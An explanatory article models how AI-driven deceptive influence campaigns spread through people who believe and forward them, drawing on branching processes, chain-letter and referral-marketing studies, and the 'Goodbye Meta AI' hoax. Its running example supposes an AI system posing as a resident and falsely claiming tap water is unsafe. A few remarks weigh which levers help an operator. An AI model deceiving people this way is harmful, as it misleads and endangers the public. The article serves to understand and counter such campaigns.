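# Can AI persuasion campaigns spread through the people they deceive?

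## How can deceived people carry a campaign, and what sets its reach?

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to change what many people believe or do. Some campaigns are deceptive, meaning that the operator hides who is behind them or spreads false claims. AI systems can now draft the messages and hold the conversations, so one operator can address a great many people separately. People who believe a false message may then pass it to friends and relatives without meaning to mislead them, and the operator neither pays for nor controls this further spread.

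A person who believes a deceptive message and passes it on in good faith is an *unwitting spreader*. How far a campaign could spread through such people depends largely on how many new spreaders each one creates on average. Francis Galton posed the underlying mathematical problem when he asked how long a surname lasts if each man has a random number of sons. Watson soon solved it, and *Branching Processes* (2007), an online notebook, retells his solution. Mathematicians call the model a branching process. Epidemiologists use it for the early stages of an outbreak, and social media researchers have borrowed it from them. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) argues that it may suit the first stages of a message's spread on Twitter.

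### From a first believer to her friends' friends

Suppose an AI system, posing as a resident in a town's online group, falsely tells a woman named Maria that the tap water is unsafe. Maria believes it and, worried for her friends, sends the claim to five of them. Four read it and do nothing. The fifth, Tom, believes it and sends it to five of his own friends, most of whom have never heard of the online group. They see a warning from Tom. The AI system acted only once, when it told Maria, and its operator may not know that Tom exists.

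Maria is a *seed*, a person whom the campaign reaches directly and who then passes the message on. (Some papers, such as *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020), use the word for the first post instead of the first person.) Tom is also an unwitting spreader, but he is not a seed because he got the message from Maria. A *cascade* is everyone who passed the message on from one starting point, arranged by who got it from whom. Maria's cascade so far has two people, her and Tom. The four friends who received the message but did nothing are not part of it.

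Other things could spread the same warning, and they behave differently. A bot is an account that software runs. It posts as often as its operator likes and stops when the platform removes it. A paid promoter stops when the money does. Both are ways of getting the message in front of more first believers, so in the arithmetic below they show up as extra seeds. Someone who knows that the warning is false and shares it anyway, for fun or for politics, recruits further people much as Tom does, and the same formulas would count that person. The difference lies in the remedy, because learning the truth changes nothing for a person who already knew it. (People who half believe a warning and forward it just in case fall somewhere in between, and old chain letters are the natural place to look for them.)

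A computer virus is the most misleading comparison for these campaigns, because it can spread without anyone believing it. In *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading*, Iribarren and Moro (2011) stress that passing on a message takes a person some effort, and that people choose recipients who might care. A virus can go to everyone in an address book, while a person might pick five. Iribarren and Moro also note that in network models where information flows through every social connection, the barrier to mass spread can vanish, so almost any rumour could reach a large part of the population. They explain that most rumours don't spread that far because people are selective about passing them on.

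### The reproduction number and the total

Two quantities describe what happens at each step. *Transmissibility*, written λ, is the probability that someone who receives the message passes it on. *Fan-out*, written r, is the average number of people to whom one spreader sends it. Both terms come from Iribarren and Moro. If a spreader sends the message to r people, and each of them becomes a spreader with probability λ, then the average number of new spreaders that each spreader creates is

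R = λ × r

This product is the *reproduction number*. *Epidemics* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) gives the same product for a disease, multiplying the number of people a patient meets by the chance of infecting each one.

The total follows from adding up the rounds. A campaign starts with S seeds. They create S × R new spreaders, who create S × R² more, and so on. (The theorem behind this step, which Roch (2023), in *Branching processes*, proves in a textbook chapter, is that the average size of a generation is the average number of offspring raised to the number of the generation.) Call the sum of all rounds T:

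T = S + SR + SR² + SR³ + …

Multiplying everything by R gives the same series without its first term, so T − RT = S. As long as R is below 1, then,

total spreaders = S / (1 − R)

Each spreader sends the message to r people. Adding the seeds themselves gives

people reached = S + rS / (1 − R)

Iribarren and Moro (2007) derive a slightly more general form of this second formula in *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks*, where seeds can have their own fan-out.

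The table uses invented numbers for a campaign with 10,000 seeds like Maria, in which every spreader sends the message to five people. The last column shows the results for the same message with twice as many seeds.

| Transmissibility (λ) | R | Total spreaders | People reached | People reached with 20,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 13,333 | about 76,700 | about 153,300 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 220,000 |
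| 18% | 0.9 | 100,000 | 510,000 | 1,020,000 |

At 5%, most spreaders are seeds. The seeds recruit 2,500 people, who recruit 625, who recruit about 156, and the spread ends within a few more rounds. Most of the 76,700 heard the warning directly from a seed. At 18%, the second round has 9,000 spreaders and the third has 8,100. The number falls so slowly that nine out of ten spreaders never had contact with the AI system.

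Real data agree with the formula rather well at low R. Iribarren and Moro (2011) tracked marketing campaigns in eleven European countries, in which subscribers to an IT company's newsletter recommended it to friends by email for a chance to win a laptop. The campaigns started from 7,225 seeds. Of the people who got a recommendation, 2,002 passed it on and 21,956 did not, so λ was 8.4%. With a fan-out of 2.96, R was about 0.25, as in the first row of the table. The model predicted an average of 4.4 people per starting point, counting those who only received the message, and the observed average was 4.34. But the newsletter was genuine and people had a prize to gain by recommending it, so this is good evidence for the arithmetic and hardly any evidence about how often people forward a false warning.

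The formulas give the final total but not how long it takes to reach it. Participants in these campaigns took a day and a half on average to pass the message on, but a few took weeks, and the duration of a cascade below the threshold depends on its slowest participants. For 10,000 seeds, Iribarren and Moro calculate that spread would last about 17 days if delays varied as little as standard models assume, but about a year with the delays they observed.

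A count of seeds also leaves out part of the operator's work, since not everyone the AI system contacts will believe the message and forward it. Suppose strangers respond to the system at the same rate as friends respond to each other. At the 5% rate in the first row, the operator must contact 200,000 people to get 10,000 seeds, and onward sharing reaches another 66,667, a third more. At 18%, the operator needs only about 55,600 first contacts, and the message reaches ten times that many people in total. In both cases, the total is the first audience divided by 1 − R, the version of the formula in Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007). The number of first contacts needed per seed depends on how often the AI system wins over strangers, and whether that is more or less often than friends win over friends is an empirical question.

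### More seeds or a more contagious message

Both formulas are proportional to the number of seeds, so doubling the seeds doubles the spreaders and the reach, whatever the value of R. Transmissibility, λ, affects the 1 − R in the denominator, so doubling it adds more when it is already high. With 10,000 seeds and a fan-out of five, doubling λ from 1% to 2% raises reach by less than 5%, from about 62,600 to 65,600. Doubling it from 5% to 10% raises reach by 43%, and doubling it from 9% to 18% multiplies reach by five. An operator gains more by doubling the seeds when λ is below about 7%, and more by doubling λ when it is above that.

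*Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016), a longer treatment of the same idea, reports a case in which both quantities varied. The advertising agency JWT bought all the advertising space on the Huffington Post for a week and ran seven ads that readers could easily share. The ad with the largest paid audience had 6,973 paid views and finished with 14,163 in all. Another had 4,073 paid views and finished with 144,161, which gave it about three quarters of the unpaid views across all seven ads. The paper's R is 0.51 for the first of these two ads and 0.97 for the second. The higher figure calls for a little caution because it was calculated from the totals, not by tracking who sent what to whom, and the unpaid views included free publicity, so a mention in the press could make an ad look very contagious.

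Nobody seems to know how to reach the steep part of the curve on purpose. Watts and colleagues describe a contest in which a group of experts failed to predict which of 60 websites would draw the most page views. They also list campaigns that used software built to encourage sharing, none of which got R above 1. A hurricane relief appeal with 7,064 seeds came closest, at 0.77, and gained 23,544 further participants. A detergent promotion had an R of only 0.04 but gained 40,679 further participants, because it started from more than 960,000 people. Watts and colleagues advised companies to buy a large first audience and treat the sharing as a bonus.

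An AI-run campaign is in much the same position. More effort and money fairly predictably bring in more seeds, but λ depends partly on luck. Automation may allow more tries. Watts and colleagues say that a marketer might have to run dozens or even hundreds of campaigns before one takes off, which is a smaller obstacle for an operator whose messages cost almost nothing to write.

The worked example may also understate the effect of a more appealing message, because it holds fan-out at five while λ rises. In the newsletter campaigns, countries where more recipients forwarded the message were also countries where each forwarder sent it to more people on average, with a correlation of 0.92. Iribarren and Moro conclude that R grows at least with the square of λ, so doubling λ could at least quadruple R. This relationship is based on a handful of country groups and a single offer, so its exact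 form deserves little weight. The direction is plausible, though, because the same person decides whether to forward a message and how many people to send it to.

The steepness also helps defenders. Cutting λ in the last row from 18% to 16% lowers R from 0.9 to 0.8 and halves the number of spreaders, from 100,000 to 50,000. The same two-point cut at the 5% level would remove about 1,600 of 13,333 spreaders. Easley and Kleinberg make a similar point about public health, that near the threshold even large efforts can be worthwhile for a small shift in R. Quarantine lowers the number of contacts, and better hygiene lowers the chance of infection at each one. For messages, the counterparts would be rules that limit forwarding and anything that makes recipients less inclined to believe or share.

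### What happens when R passes 1

With a fan-out of five, the water warning reaches R = 1 when λ is 20%. At that point the denominator of both formulas is zero, so both are undefined. Mathematicians call spread *subcritical* when R is below 1 and *supercritical* when it is above 1. At a λ of 25%, R is 1.25 and each round is a quarter larger than the one before, so 10,000 spreaders are followed by 12,500 and then 15,625. The twentieth round after the seeds would have about 870,000 spreaders, who would need more than four million people who had not yet seen the warning.

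Tom can't recruit a friend who already has the message, so the effective R shrinks as the message spreads. If spreaders' friends are a fair sample of the population, an R of 1.25 falls to 1 once a fifth of the population has received the message, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. After that, each round is smaller than the last. A supercritical campaign therefore also ends, but its final size depends mainly on the size of the population open to it (a town, the speakers of a language, the users of an app) and only weakly on the number of seeds.

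R is only an average, so a single cascade can easily fall short of it, even when R is above 1. At a λ of 25%, the chance that all five of Maria's friends ignore the message is 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24%, so nearly one seed in four recruits nobody. Other cascades last a step or two and then stop. Easley and Kleinberg call this "unlucky", even when it happens to an ultra-contagious disease.

How often a cascade dies out depends on how unevenly people forward the message. If every spreader sends it to exactly five people, about 55% of cascades with one seed die out when R is 1.25. If the number of people each spreader recruits follows a Poisson distribution with the same average, the equation in Roch gives about 63%. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) uses a simple rule for diseases, under which the chance is 1/R, here 80%.

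By their rule, an outbreak with several independent starters dies out only if all of them fail, so the chance of that is 1/R raised to the power of the number of starters. Ten starters bring it down from 80% to 11%, and 21 bring it below 1%. Where individuals differ as widely as patients did in the SARS outbreak of 2003, Hartfield and Alizon estimate that a disease needs about four times as many starters to be sure of taking hold, which is still fewer than a hundred in this example. If R is above 1, a person who tells a few friends a hoax still needs luck for it to spread, but the operator of an automated campaign with 10,000 starters does not. If R is below 1, growth can't sustain itself however many starters there are, and reach stays in proportion to what the operator puts in.

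### Where the model errs

The formulas treat each decision to forward as independent. *Criticality and Popularity in Social Networks* (Mayerhofer, 2021), which builds models of this kind for social media, states that branching can only approximate spread on a real network. One reason is that outside events affect many cascades at once. The formulas overstate reach when a public correction from the water company lowers λ for everyone who hears it, and understate reach when a newspaper repeats the warning and creates new seeds. For a false claim, overstatement seems more likely, because a claim that spreads widely also attracts people who check it. Independence also fails if people join in only after several others have, which researchers call complex contagion. The formulas then overstate spread from scattered seeds and may understate it in close-knit groups, where several copies of a message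 arrive together.

It also treats people as identical, but they vary widely. People who made recommendations in the newsletter campaigns sent 2.6 on average, but about 2% of them sent more than ten. One cascade in Spain reached 122 people. Iribarren and Moro calculate that if people had varied only mildly around the average, a cascade that size would occur about once in every trillion seeds. Diseases show the same pattern. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, found that a model of monkeypox that allowed for differences between patients predicted more isolated cases, more large chains and fewer medium-sized ones. Assuming that people are identical therefore understates both the number of cascades that fail to spread and the size of the biggest ones. One very large cascade isn't enough to conclude that R is above 1.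 The average total over 10,000 seeds is barely affected, though, because it depends only on the average R.

That holds only while the average stays constant from one round to the next, and some evidence suggests that it rises. In the detergent promotion, the first round of recruited friends was 3.6% of the size of the original mailing list. The next three rounds were 14%, 19% and 21% of the size of the round before. People who came in through a friend were evidently keener than people on a mailing list. In the newsletter campaigns, too, people who had heard from a friend sent slightly more recommendations than seeds did. Iribarren and Moro attribute this partly to trust in the sender and partly to the fact that a message passed from friend to friend tends to reach people with many friends. An estimate of R based only on the behaviour of seeds will probably be too low.

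Overlap between friends has the opposite effect, and near the threshold it may be the largest error of all. Maria and Tom know some of the same people, but the formula counts every message as reaching somebody new, so it overstates reach. It also overstates R, because a person who already has the warning can't be recruited twice. If one message in five goes to somebody who has already had it, the effective fan-out drops from five to four. At a λ of 5%, this reduces reach from about 76,700 to 60,000, which is a tolerable error. At 18%, R falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and reach falls from 510,000 to about 153,000.

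Easley and Kleinberg give an extreme case in which people are arranged in a long row of pairs, and each person can infect only the two people in the next pair, each with probability 2/3. Each case causes 4/3 new ones on average, which would normally give the spread a chance of growing forever. But even when both members of a pair are infected, there is a 1 in 81 chance that neither infects anyone in the next pair, so over enough pairs the spread is certain to stop. Real friendship networks are less restricted, though families, workplaces and small group chats tend to be more like this. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found fewer long chains in their monkeypox data than any of their models predicted. They suggested that the disease may have been using up the people within easy reach, but said they could not confirm this from the data. For the same reason, Iribarren and Moro limit their formula to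 conditions well below the threshold, where cascades from different seeds don't run into each other. In the invented example, that makes the 510,000 in the last row much less trustworthy than the 76,700 in the first.

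## What do chain letters show about hoaxes forwarded in good faith?

Most forwarded messages leave no record of who sent them to whom. The petitions people used to pass around by email are an exception, because each signer added their name to the bottom of a list before sending the letter to friends. A copy with 300 names shows the order in which those people forwarded it, so anyone who collects enough copies can reconstruct much of how the letter spread.

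In *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008) traced the spread of two petitions. One began circulating in 1995 and claimed to gather support for US government funding of public radio and television. The other, from 2002 and 2003, claimed to organise opposition to the coming war in Iraq. Both originated in hoaxes and naive misunderstandings, but the researchers' impression, which was not based on a survey, was that almost all signers believed the petitions were authentic. In some copies, someone had replaced names on the list with those of political figures, so at least a few people were probably joking.

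The deception was also fairly mild. People who opposed the war only had to believe that somebody would collect their signatures, which is easier to accept than a false warning about tap water. The petitions are good evidence that people will pass on a false appeal that suits their existing views, but weaker evidence that they will pass on one that would first have to change their minds.

### From lists of names to a tree

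Suppose one copy of a petition lists Ana, Ben and Chloe, and another lists Ana, Ben and Dev. Then the petition went from Ana to Ben, who sent it to both Chloe and Dev. Each further copy adds a branch to this tree or lengthens one. Signers are missing from the tree if their own copy, and every copy descended from it, stays in private inboxes.

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg found 637 distinct copies of the Iraq petition in public mailing-list archives. The lists conflicted in places because people had dropped, repeated or reordered names. The researchers counted how many copies contained each pair of neighbouring names and kept the links that appeared in the most copies. They had to discard only 483 of 19,784 links to get a consistent tree. After some further pruning, the tree contained 18,119 signers.

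The tree was very long and thin. The median signer was 288 steps from the first signer, and at most 82 signers were at any one distance from the first. Ninety-four percent of signers had exactly one visible successor. The public broadcasting petition had a similar shape.

Simple models of contagion instead predict that a letter will spread widely in a few steps. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg simulated one such model on a network of 4.4 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal. Each recipient had a 35% chance of forwarding the letter to all their friends, and some of those who did also posted it publicly. The visible part of the simulated cascades had a median depth of 5 and a median width of 9,625, and only 19% of signers had a single successor.

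The researchers pointed to tight groups of friends and uneven delays to explain the difference. Suppose a signer sends the letter to five friends who all know each other. If all five sign at once, they create five branches, each with one new name. If they sign on different days, the second friend may already have a copy with the first friend's name on it. In the model, people sign the longest list they have received, so the five friends end up on one branch, one below another. Replying to everyone on the original email has the same effect, because it sends the longer list back to the same group.

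With both habits in the model, the simulated trees came close to the real one in depth, width and the share of signers with a single successor. But the match required people to reply to the group about 95% of the time and to post publicly about 22% of the time. At that posting rate, a tree of 18,119 signers would contain about 4,000 public copies, while the real tree had 620.

### Rare survivors, seen in part

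Golub and Jackson, in *Using selection bias to explain the observed structure of internet diffusions* (2010), used a plain branching process of the kind described in the previous section, without needing friendship groups or delays. Each signer sends the letter to 30 new people, and each recipient signs with a probability of just under one in 30, so R is slightly below 1.

They then imitated how researchers come across chain letters. They sampled about 70 signers from each simulated cascade, matching the number of copies used to reconstruct the part of the public broadcasting petition they were trying to reproduce. They rebuilt only the lines of people leading to those signers, and kept the resulting tree only if it had between 2,442 and 3,250 signers. The 10,000 trees they kept were fairly close to the real one in depth and width, and even closer in how many visible successors each signer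 had. On average, changing the number of successors for 0.6% of the signers in a simulated tree would have made its distribution of successors identical to the real one.

The rebuilt tree is thin because the sample of copies is incomplete. Some signers in the simulations had as many as eight successors, but all eight appear in the rebuilt tree only if each leads to a sampled copy, which is very unlikely. In *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Liben-Nowell (2011) proved that in any tree with a limit on the number of successors per person, the share of visible signers with a single successor approaches 100% as public copies get rarer.

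The visible tree for the Iraq petition had 557 endpoints, and a tree with 557 endpoints can have at most 556 forks. At least 17,006 of the 18,119 signers, or 93.9%, therefore had exactly one visible successor. The observed figure was 94.3%, barely above that minimum, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how people forwarded the letter.

Sampling can't explain the depth in the same way, since a copy with hundreds of names passed through hundreds of people (apart from a few duplicated entries). The depth also depends on R. A letter whose signers doubled at every step would pass 173,000 signers, the estimated total for the Iraq petition, in 17 steps. When R is close to 1, the number of new signers hardly grows from one step to the next, so a letter needs many steps to become large. The typical depth of such a cascade grows roughly with the square root of its size, and the square root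 of 173,000 is 416, not far from the observed 288.

Most letters in a process like this stop spreading almost immediately. According to a passage from Golub and Jackson's paper, quoted in Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010), these small cascades have virtually no chance of being observed. Researchers therefore see the few letters that spread widely by chance.

The branching explanation is better, mainly because it assumes much less. It doesn't rule out a role for group replies and slow answers, and Golub and Jackson chose their fan-out of 30 somewhat arbitrarily, after a short search for values that worked. Deciding between the two accounts would take address lists and timestamps from neighbouring signers, and almost none survive. But a long, thin cascade is no longer a sign that anything unusual happened.

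### 173,000 signers and 3.5 million copies

Chierichetti and colleagues also estimated how much of the Iraq cascade was missing. To do this, they needed the probability that a signer would post a copy where a search could find it. They used the 17,562 signers who appear in the tree because somebody further down the branch posted. Of these, 63 (0.36%) had posted a copy themselves. The other 557 signers, at the ends of the visible branches, appear only because they posted, so including them would have biased the estimate. If the 620 public copies in the tree came from 0.36% of all signers, there were about 173,000 signers, and the visible tree contains roughly one in ten of them.

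To estimate how many copies the signers sent, the researchers counted the recipients of 147 emails with intact address lists, taken from the two petitions and a third one about drunk driving. The emails had an average of 20.37 recipients, with a median of 14 and a maximum of 141. At that average, 173,000 signers would have sent about 3.5 million copies. The copies presumably reached fewer people than that, since one person could get the letter from several friends.

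The estimate of 173,000 signers is useful only as an order of magnitude. It would have at least a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth if every signer decided independently whether to post, but the real signers weren't independent. Of the 63 who posted, 48 were within ten steps of the end of a branch, probably because friends sent their copies to the same mailing lists. The posting rate was 0.90% near the ends and 0.12% elsewhere. Applying the higher rate to the whole cascade would give about 69,000 signers, and the lower one about 505,000.

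### Why the average is always about one

These totals seem to show how contagious the petition was. People signed 173,000 of the 3.5 million copies, or 4.9%. Multiplying that share by a fan-out of 20.37 gives an R of almost exactly 1.

Any large cascade would give the same answer. Every signer except the first got the letter from one earlier signer, so a finished cascade of n people contains n − 1 successors. The average number of successors per person is therefore

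(n − 1) / n

For Maria and Tom, the two spreaders of the false water warning in the previous section, this is 1/2. For a cascade of ten people it is 0.9, and for one of 173,000 it is 0.99999. It makes no difference whether the letter had a low R and extraordinary luck, or began with an R of 3 and ran out of people. (Golub and Jackson used the same formula to choose the R for their simulations, so the fact that their R is just below 1 isn't an independent finding either.)

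The size of the cascade is better evidence of R than the average number of successors per signer. If the number of successors followed a Poisson distribution, about one letter in 520 would reach 173,000 signers with R at 1. With R at 0.99, about one in 60 million would, and with R at 0.9 it would practically never happen. Real numbers of successors vary more than this, which makes huge cascades less rare, but the Iraq petition probably still had an R close to 1, or above 1 for a while among opponents of the war.

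That doesn't make it typical. The average R across all such petitions depends on how many were started, including those that went nowhere. If there were 1,000 petitions and the other 999 gathered two signers each, the formula for total spreaders, S / (1 − R), would give an average R of 0.99. With 100,000 petitions R would be 0.73, and with a million it would be 0.54. Nobody knows which figure is closest, because failed petitions rarely end up in a public archive. Anyone who uses famous hoaxes to estimate a future campaign's reach has the same problem.

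The totals do show that a message can reach many people even if most recipients ignore it. The petition's signers made up for a low response by writing to twenty people at a time. Recipients in the newsletter campaigns described earlier were more likely to pass the message on, but they sent it to only about three people each, too few for it to spread far.

### How copying changes a message

A message that passes through hundreds of people can change at every step. In the Iraq petition, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg found blocks of up to five names missing from some copies, and blocks of up to 20 names that appeared twice. In one copy, somebody had mixed together the ends of two different lists.

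Older paper letters changed far more. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, compared 33 versions of a letter that promised good luck to people who passed it on and threatened those who didn't. Bennett had collected them between 1980 and 1995. The 33 versions had 15 different titles and gave 25 different names for the original author. One sum of money in the letter ranged from $1,755 to $7,775,000. The researchers suspect that people photocopied each letter until it was barely legible, and then somebody retyped it and introduced new errors.

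The researchers worked out which versions descended from which by compressing the letters on a computer, first separately and then in pairs. Two letters that share a lot of text take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved indicates how closely related they are. In the resulting family tree, the parts that a letter needed in order to spread had not changed at all. The particular misfortunes said to befall people who broke the chain had changed more, and unfamiliar names had changed most. This pattern could arise even if people copied the important parts no more carefully than the rest. Someone may well have left out the request to make copies now and then, but those letters would have stopped circulating and nobody would have collected them.

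The number of copies of a luck letter is also a poor measure of how many people believe it. Making a few photocopies costs little, so a recipient who thinks the threat is almost certainly nonsense may still make them, just in case.

Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, studied the same process on a much larger scale. Between 2009 and 2011, Facebook had no button for sharing another person's text, so people copied and pasted it. The researchers traced 4,087 messages with more than 460 million copies in total. In one of them, a statement about access to health care, 11% of copies introduced a change. At that rate, the chance that a text survives ten successive copies intact is 0.89 to the tenth power, or 31%. A filter that looks for the exact original wording would soon miss most of the copies at the ends of long chains. (Forward buttons and screenshots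 reproduce a message exactly, so this applies mainly to text that people copy by hand.)

Most of the changes made no difference. The variants' popularity was close to what a model predicts if every copy is equally likely to be copied again. Explicit requests to repost and phrases that invited readers to identify with a group or cause were the main features associated with wider copying. Variants with the most successful of these phrases had two to three times as many copies as other variants of the same message. Those figures probably overstate the effect, because Adamic and colleagues picked the most successful phrases from a large number. People also carried successful wording from one message to another. A stock taunt aimed at readers who wouldn't repost appeared in 144 messages, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had already used it elsewhere or had a friend who had.

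Forwarding a message in good faith does not keep it accurate. One child-abduction alert circulated with the same car and number plate but different locations, including Kentucky, Quebec and Washington, and some versions listed several at once. The people who reposted it were presumably trying to help.

People who copy a message can even reverse its meaning. Adamic and colleagues scored users' stated politics from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative. People who posted the original health care statement averaged −0.87. Other users rewrote it as an attack on government involvement in health care, and people who posted these versions averaged between 0.88 and 0.97. The text reached conservatives only after users had replaced the original argument. The operator of a deceptive campaign would lose control of a message rewritten this way, and counting all its variants together would overstate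 the campaign's influence.

### "Goodbye Meta AI"

The devices used in old chain letters still work. In September 2024, Instagram and Facebook users began posting a notice headed "Goodbye Meta AI", which falsely claimed that posting it would stop Meta, which owns both platforms, from using their data for AI. The notice warned that Meta would treat silence as consent, much as the luck letters threatened anyone who broke the chain. More than 600,000 people had shared the notice, according to Cawthorne (2024) in *Looking at the 'Goodbye Meta AI' hoax*. Time magazine reported that they included celebrities such as the actress Julianne Moore.

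Only the reference to AI was new. The Philippine fact-checking organisation Vera Files (2024) had examined a similar notice six months earlier and reported that Meta and news organisations had been debunking versions of it since 2012. Twelve years of corrections had evidently not stopped people from reposting it when they had a new worry about their data. Meta covered many of the 2024 posts with a "false information" label.

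*Sharing the viral 'Goodbye Meta AI' post won't protect your data* (El Atillah, 2024) described hundreds of thousands of users as misled. Some surely were, but reposting a notice takes a few seconds, and people who doubted its legal force could still have posted it as a precaution. The notice had several times as many sharers as the estimate for the Iraq petition, but it didn't necessarily have a higher R. A celebrity's post reaches many followers directly, so the notice could have collected 600,000 sharers in far fewer than 288 steps.

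## Do rewards for recruiting others make a message spread by itself?

Referral marketing is a good place to look for evidence that a reward can push R above 1. Companies offer customers who recruit others something more tangible than the good fortune promised by the luck letters, such as a discount or a chance to win a prize. To know whom to reward, they record who recruited whom. Their records include the many people who recruited nobody, who are missing from collections of chain letters.

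### A chance to win a laptop

In the newsletter campaigns that Iribarren and Moro tracked in eleven European countries, participants typed friends' addresses into a web form, and a server sent the recommendations. A recommendation counted towards the prize draw only if the recipient clicked its link. If a recommendation won, both sender and recipient received the prize. People therefore had a reason to write to many friends, but only to those who might be interested.

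The offer reached 31,183 people, and the largest cascade included 146 of them. R was about 0.25 overall but ranged from 0.15 in France to 0.40 in Spain, although the offer, prize and rules were the same everywhere.

If fan-out had stayed at its average of 2.96, transmissibility would have had to reach about 34%, four times the actual 8.4%, for R to equal 1. The threshold may be closer than that, because fan-out was higher where transmissibility was higher. In France, 6.2% of recipients forwarded the offer, to 2.5 people each on average. In Spain, 11.5% did, to 3.45 people each. Iribarren and Moro fitted a straight line to the figures from all the markets:

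r = 1 + 22.48 × λ

On this line, R reaches 1 when λ is about 19% and fan-out is about 5.3. *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (Iribarren and Moro, 2011) also fits a curve that levels off as λ rises, which puts the threshold at a λ of about 23%. Both estimates are imprecise because they are extrapolated from six groups of countries, none with a λ above 11.5%, but they are still good reasons to distrust the 34%.

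Willingness to forward the offer also rose from round to round. Of the people who heard from a seed, 7.8% passed it on, followed by 9.7% in the next round and 10.9% in the one after. Iribarren and Moro think that people chose friends who were likely to be interested, so the offer gradually reached keener groups. But much of the rise could simply be because countries with a high R supplied a growing share of each later round. Even if R had stayed constant within every country group, the combined R would have risen from 0.24 to 0.32 over the first four rounds, close to the observed rise from 0.22 to 0.33.

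We can't tell from these campaigns how much the prize contributed, because nobody ran the same campaign without one. Delays varied widely. The average was a day and a half, but a few people took as long as 69 days and many were very quick. *Impact of Human Activity Patterns on the Dynamics of Information Diffusion* (Iribarren and Moro, 2009) fits a curve to the delays with a median of only about four hours.

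The slowest people determine how long a campaign lasts only when R is below 1. When R is above 1, the fastest people matter most, because someone who forwards a message within minutes can start several more rounds before a slower recipient reads it. Iribarren and Moro calculate that growth could then be ten times as fast as an estimate based on the average delay, and that a successful email would spread within hours. A correction that takes a day to prepare could come too late.

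### What happens when people send more

*The Dynamics of Viral Marketing* (Leskovec, Adamic and Huberman, 2007) studied a reward that depended on sales. After buying a book, album or film from a large online retailer, customers could email recommendations to friends. The first friend to buy the item through the emailed link within a week got 10% off, and the sender got a 10% credit. From June 2001 to May 2003, 3.9 million people sent or received 15.6 million recommendations.

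About one recommendation in 92 led to a recorded purchase, and the rate ranged from one in 69 for books to one in 203 for videos. Only 0.7% of people who heard from an original buyer bought the item and recommended it in turn. Those who did sent 5.3 recommendations on average, so R at this step was about 0.04. The programme grew by a steady 165,000 users a month, and 94% of senders made their first recommendation without having received one.

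The same calculation gives an R of about 0.9 four steps into a cascade. Leskovec and colleagues suggest that only very heavily recommended products got that far. Measuring R from the long cascades alone would have made the programme seem close to spreading by itself.

One customer sent 83,729 recommendations. But for books, music and videos, the number of purchases a sender generated rose quickly up to about ten recommendations, then levelled off or fell. Repeated recommendations to the same friend also became less effective. When one person sent another at least ten book recommendations, the success rate held steady for the first three and later fell to about half its initial level. For DVDs, it fell from the start. The researchers warn that too large an incentive can weaken the friendships a marketer is trying to use.

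Increasing fan-out can therefore reduce transmissibility. Suppose Maria would normally send a message to five friends, each with a 10% chance of passing it on, which gives an R of 0.5. A reward persuades her to add five acquaintances who are half as likely to pass it on. Her fan-out doubles, but the average chance of passing it on falls to 7.5%, so R rises only to 0.75. The newsletter data show the opposite pattern because they compare audiences with different levels of interest in the same offer. They don't show that paying people to send more messages makes the recipients more responsive.

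A reward can also make recipients suspicious. Leskovec and colleagues note that someone who gets a recommendation may wonder whether the friend just wants the discount. *Referral Contagion* (Gershon and Jiang, 2024) reviews research finding that people who might recommend something worry about this too. A reward may therefore persuade some people to share while discouraging others. In the DVD part of the retailer's programme, strangers even used websites to ask each other for recommendations so they could get the discount.

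In a more recent and much larger test, Gershon and Jiang analysed ten years of data on 41.2 million customers of a company that pays cash back on shopping. When a customer brought in a friend who registered and bought something, the customer got a bonus, most recently $10, and the friend got $10 too. Customers brought in an average of 0.22 new customers each, and only 8.8% brought in anyone.

Customers who had joined through a referral made more referrals themselves, averaging 0.30 each against 0.18 for other customers. Differences in how much they shopped explained only part of the gap. In experiments with imagined scenarios, people who pictured joining through a friend also found it more socially acceptable to refer others. So the rise in later rounds of the newsletter campaigns may be partly real, but it is small compared with the distance to the threshold at which a message spreads by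 itself. In a field experiment, reminding referred customers how they had joined increased their referrals by 21%, which would raise 0.30 to only 0.36.

### Large audiences and shared prizes

A large first audience can make up for a low R. The seven ads in the Huffington Post experiment had a combined R of 0.86. Watts and colleagues counted 30,175 paid views and 218,844 views in total, a sevenfold gain. Without the most successful ad, the gain would have been less than threefold. A gun-control petition started by the father of a pupil killed in the Columbine school shooting had an R of 0.58 and grew from 22,582 people to 54,172.

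After a message has spread, it is easy to overlook how large its first audience was. Burger King's "subservient chicken" website became a famous example of viral marketing, but Watts and colleagues point out that a multi-million-dollar television campaign had promoted it. Anyone who saw only friends sharing the link would have greatly overestimated its R.

One reward scheme paid people for indirect recruits as well. In 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons at undisclosed locations around the United States and offered a prize to the first team to find them all. In *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (2010), Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues describe how their team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. They set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder $1,000, that person's recruiter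 $500, and so on. Because the payments halved at each step, the total for a balloon could never exceed $4,000.

An ordinary prize gives people a reason to keep quiet, since everyone they tell becomes a rival. Under the MIT scheme, people could profit from a friend's success. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (Duhaime, Bond and colleagues, 2019) explains that it was worth telling even someone who would never see a balloon but knew many other people.

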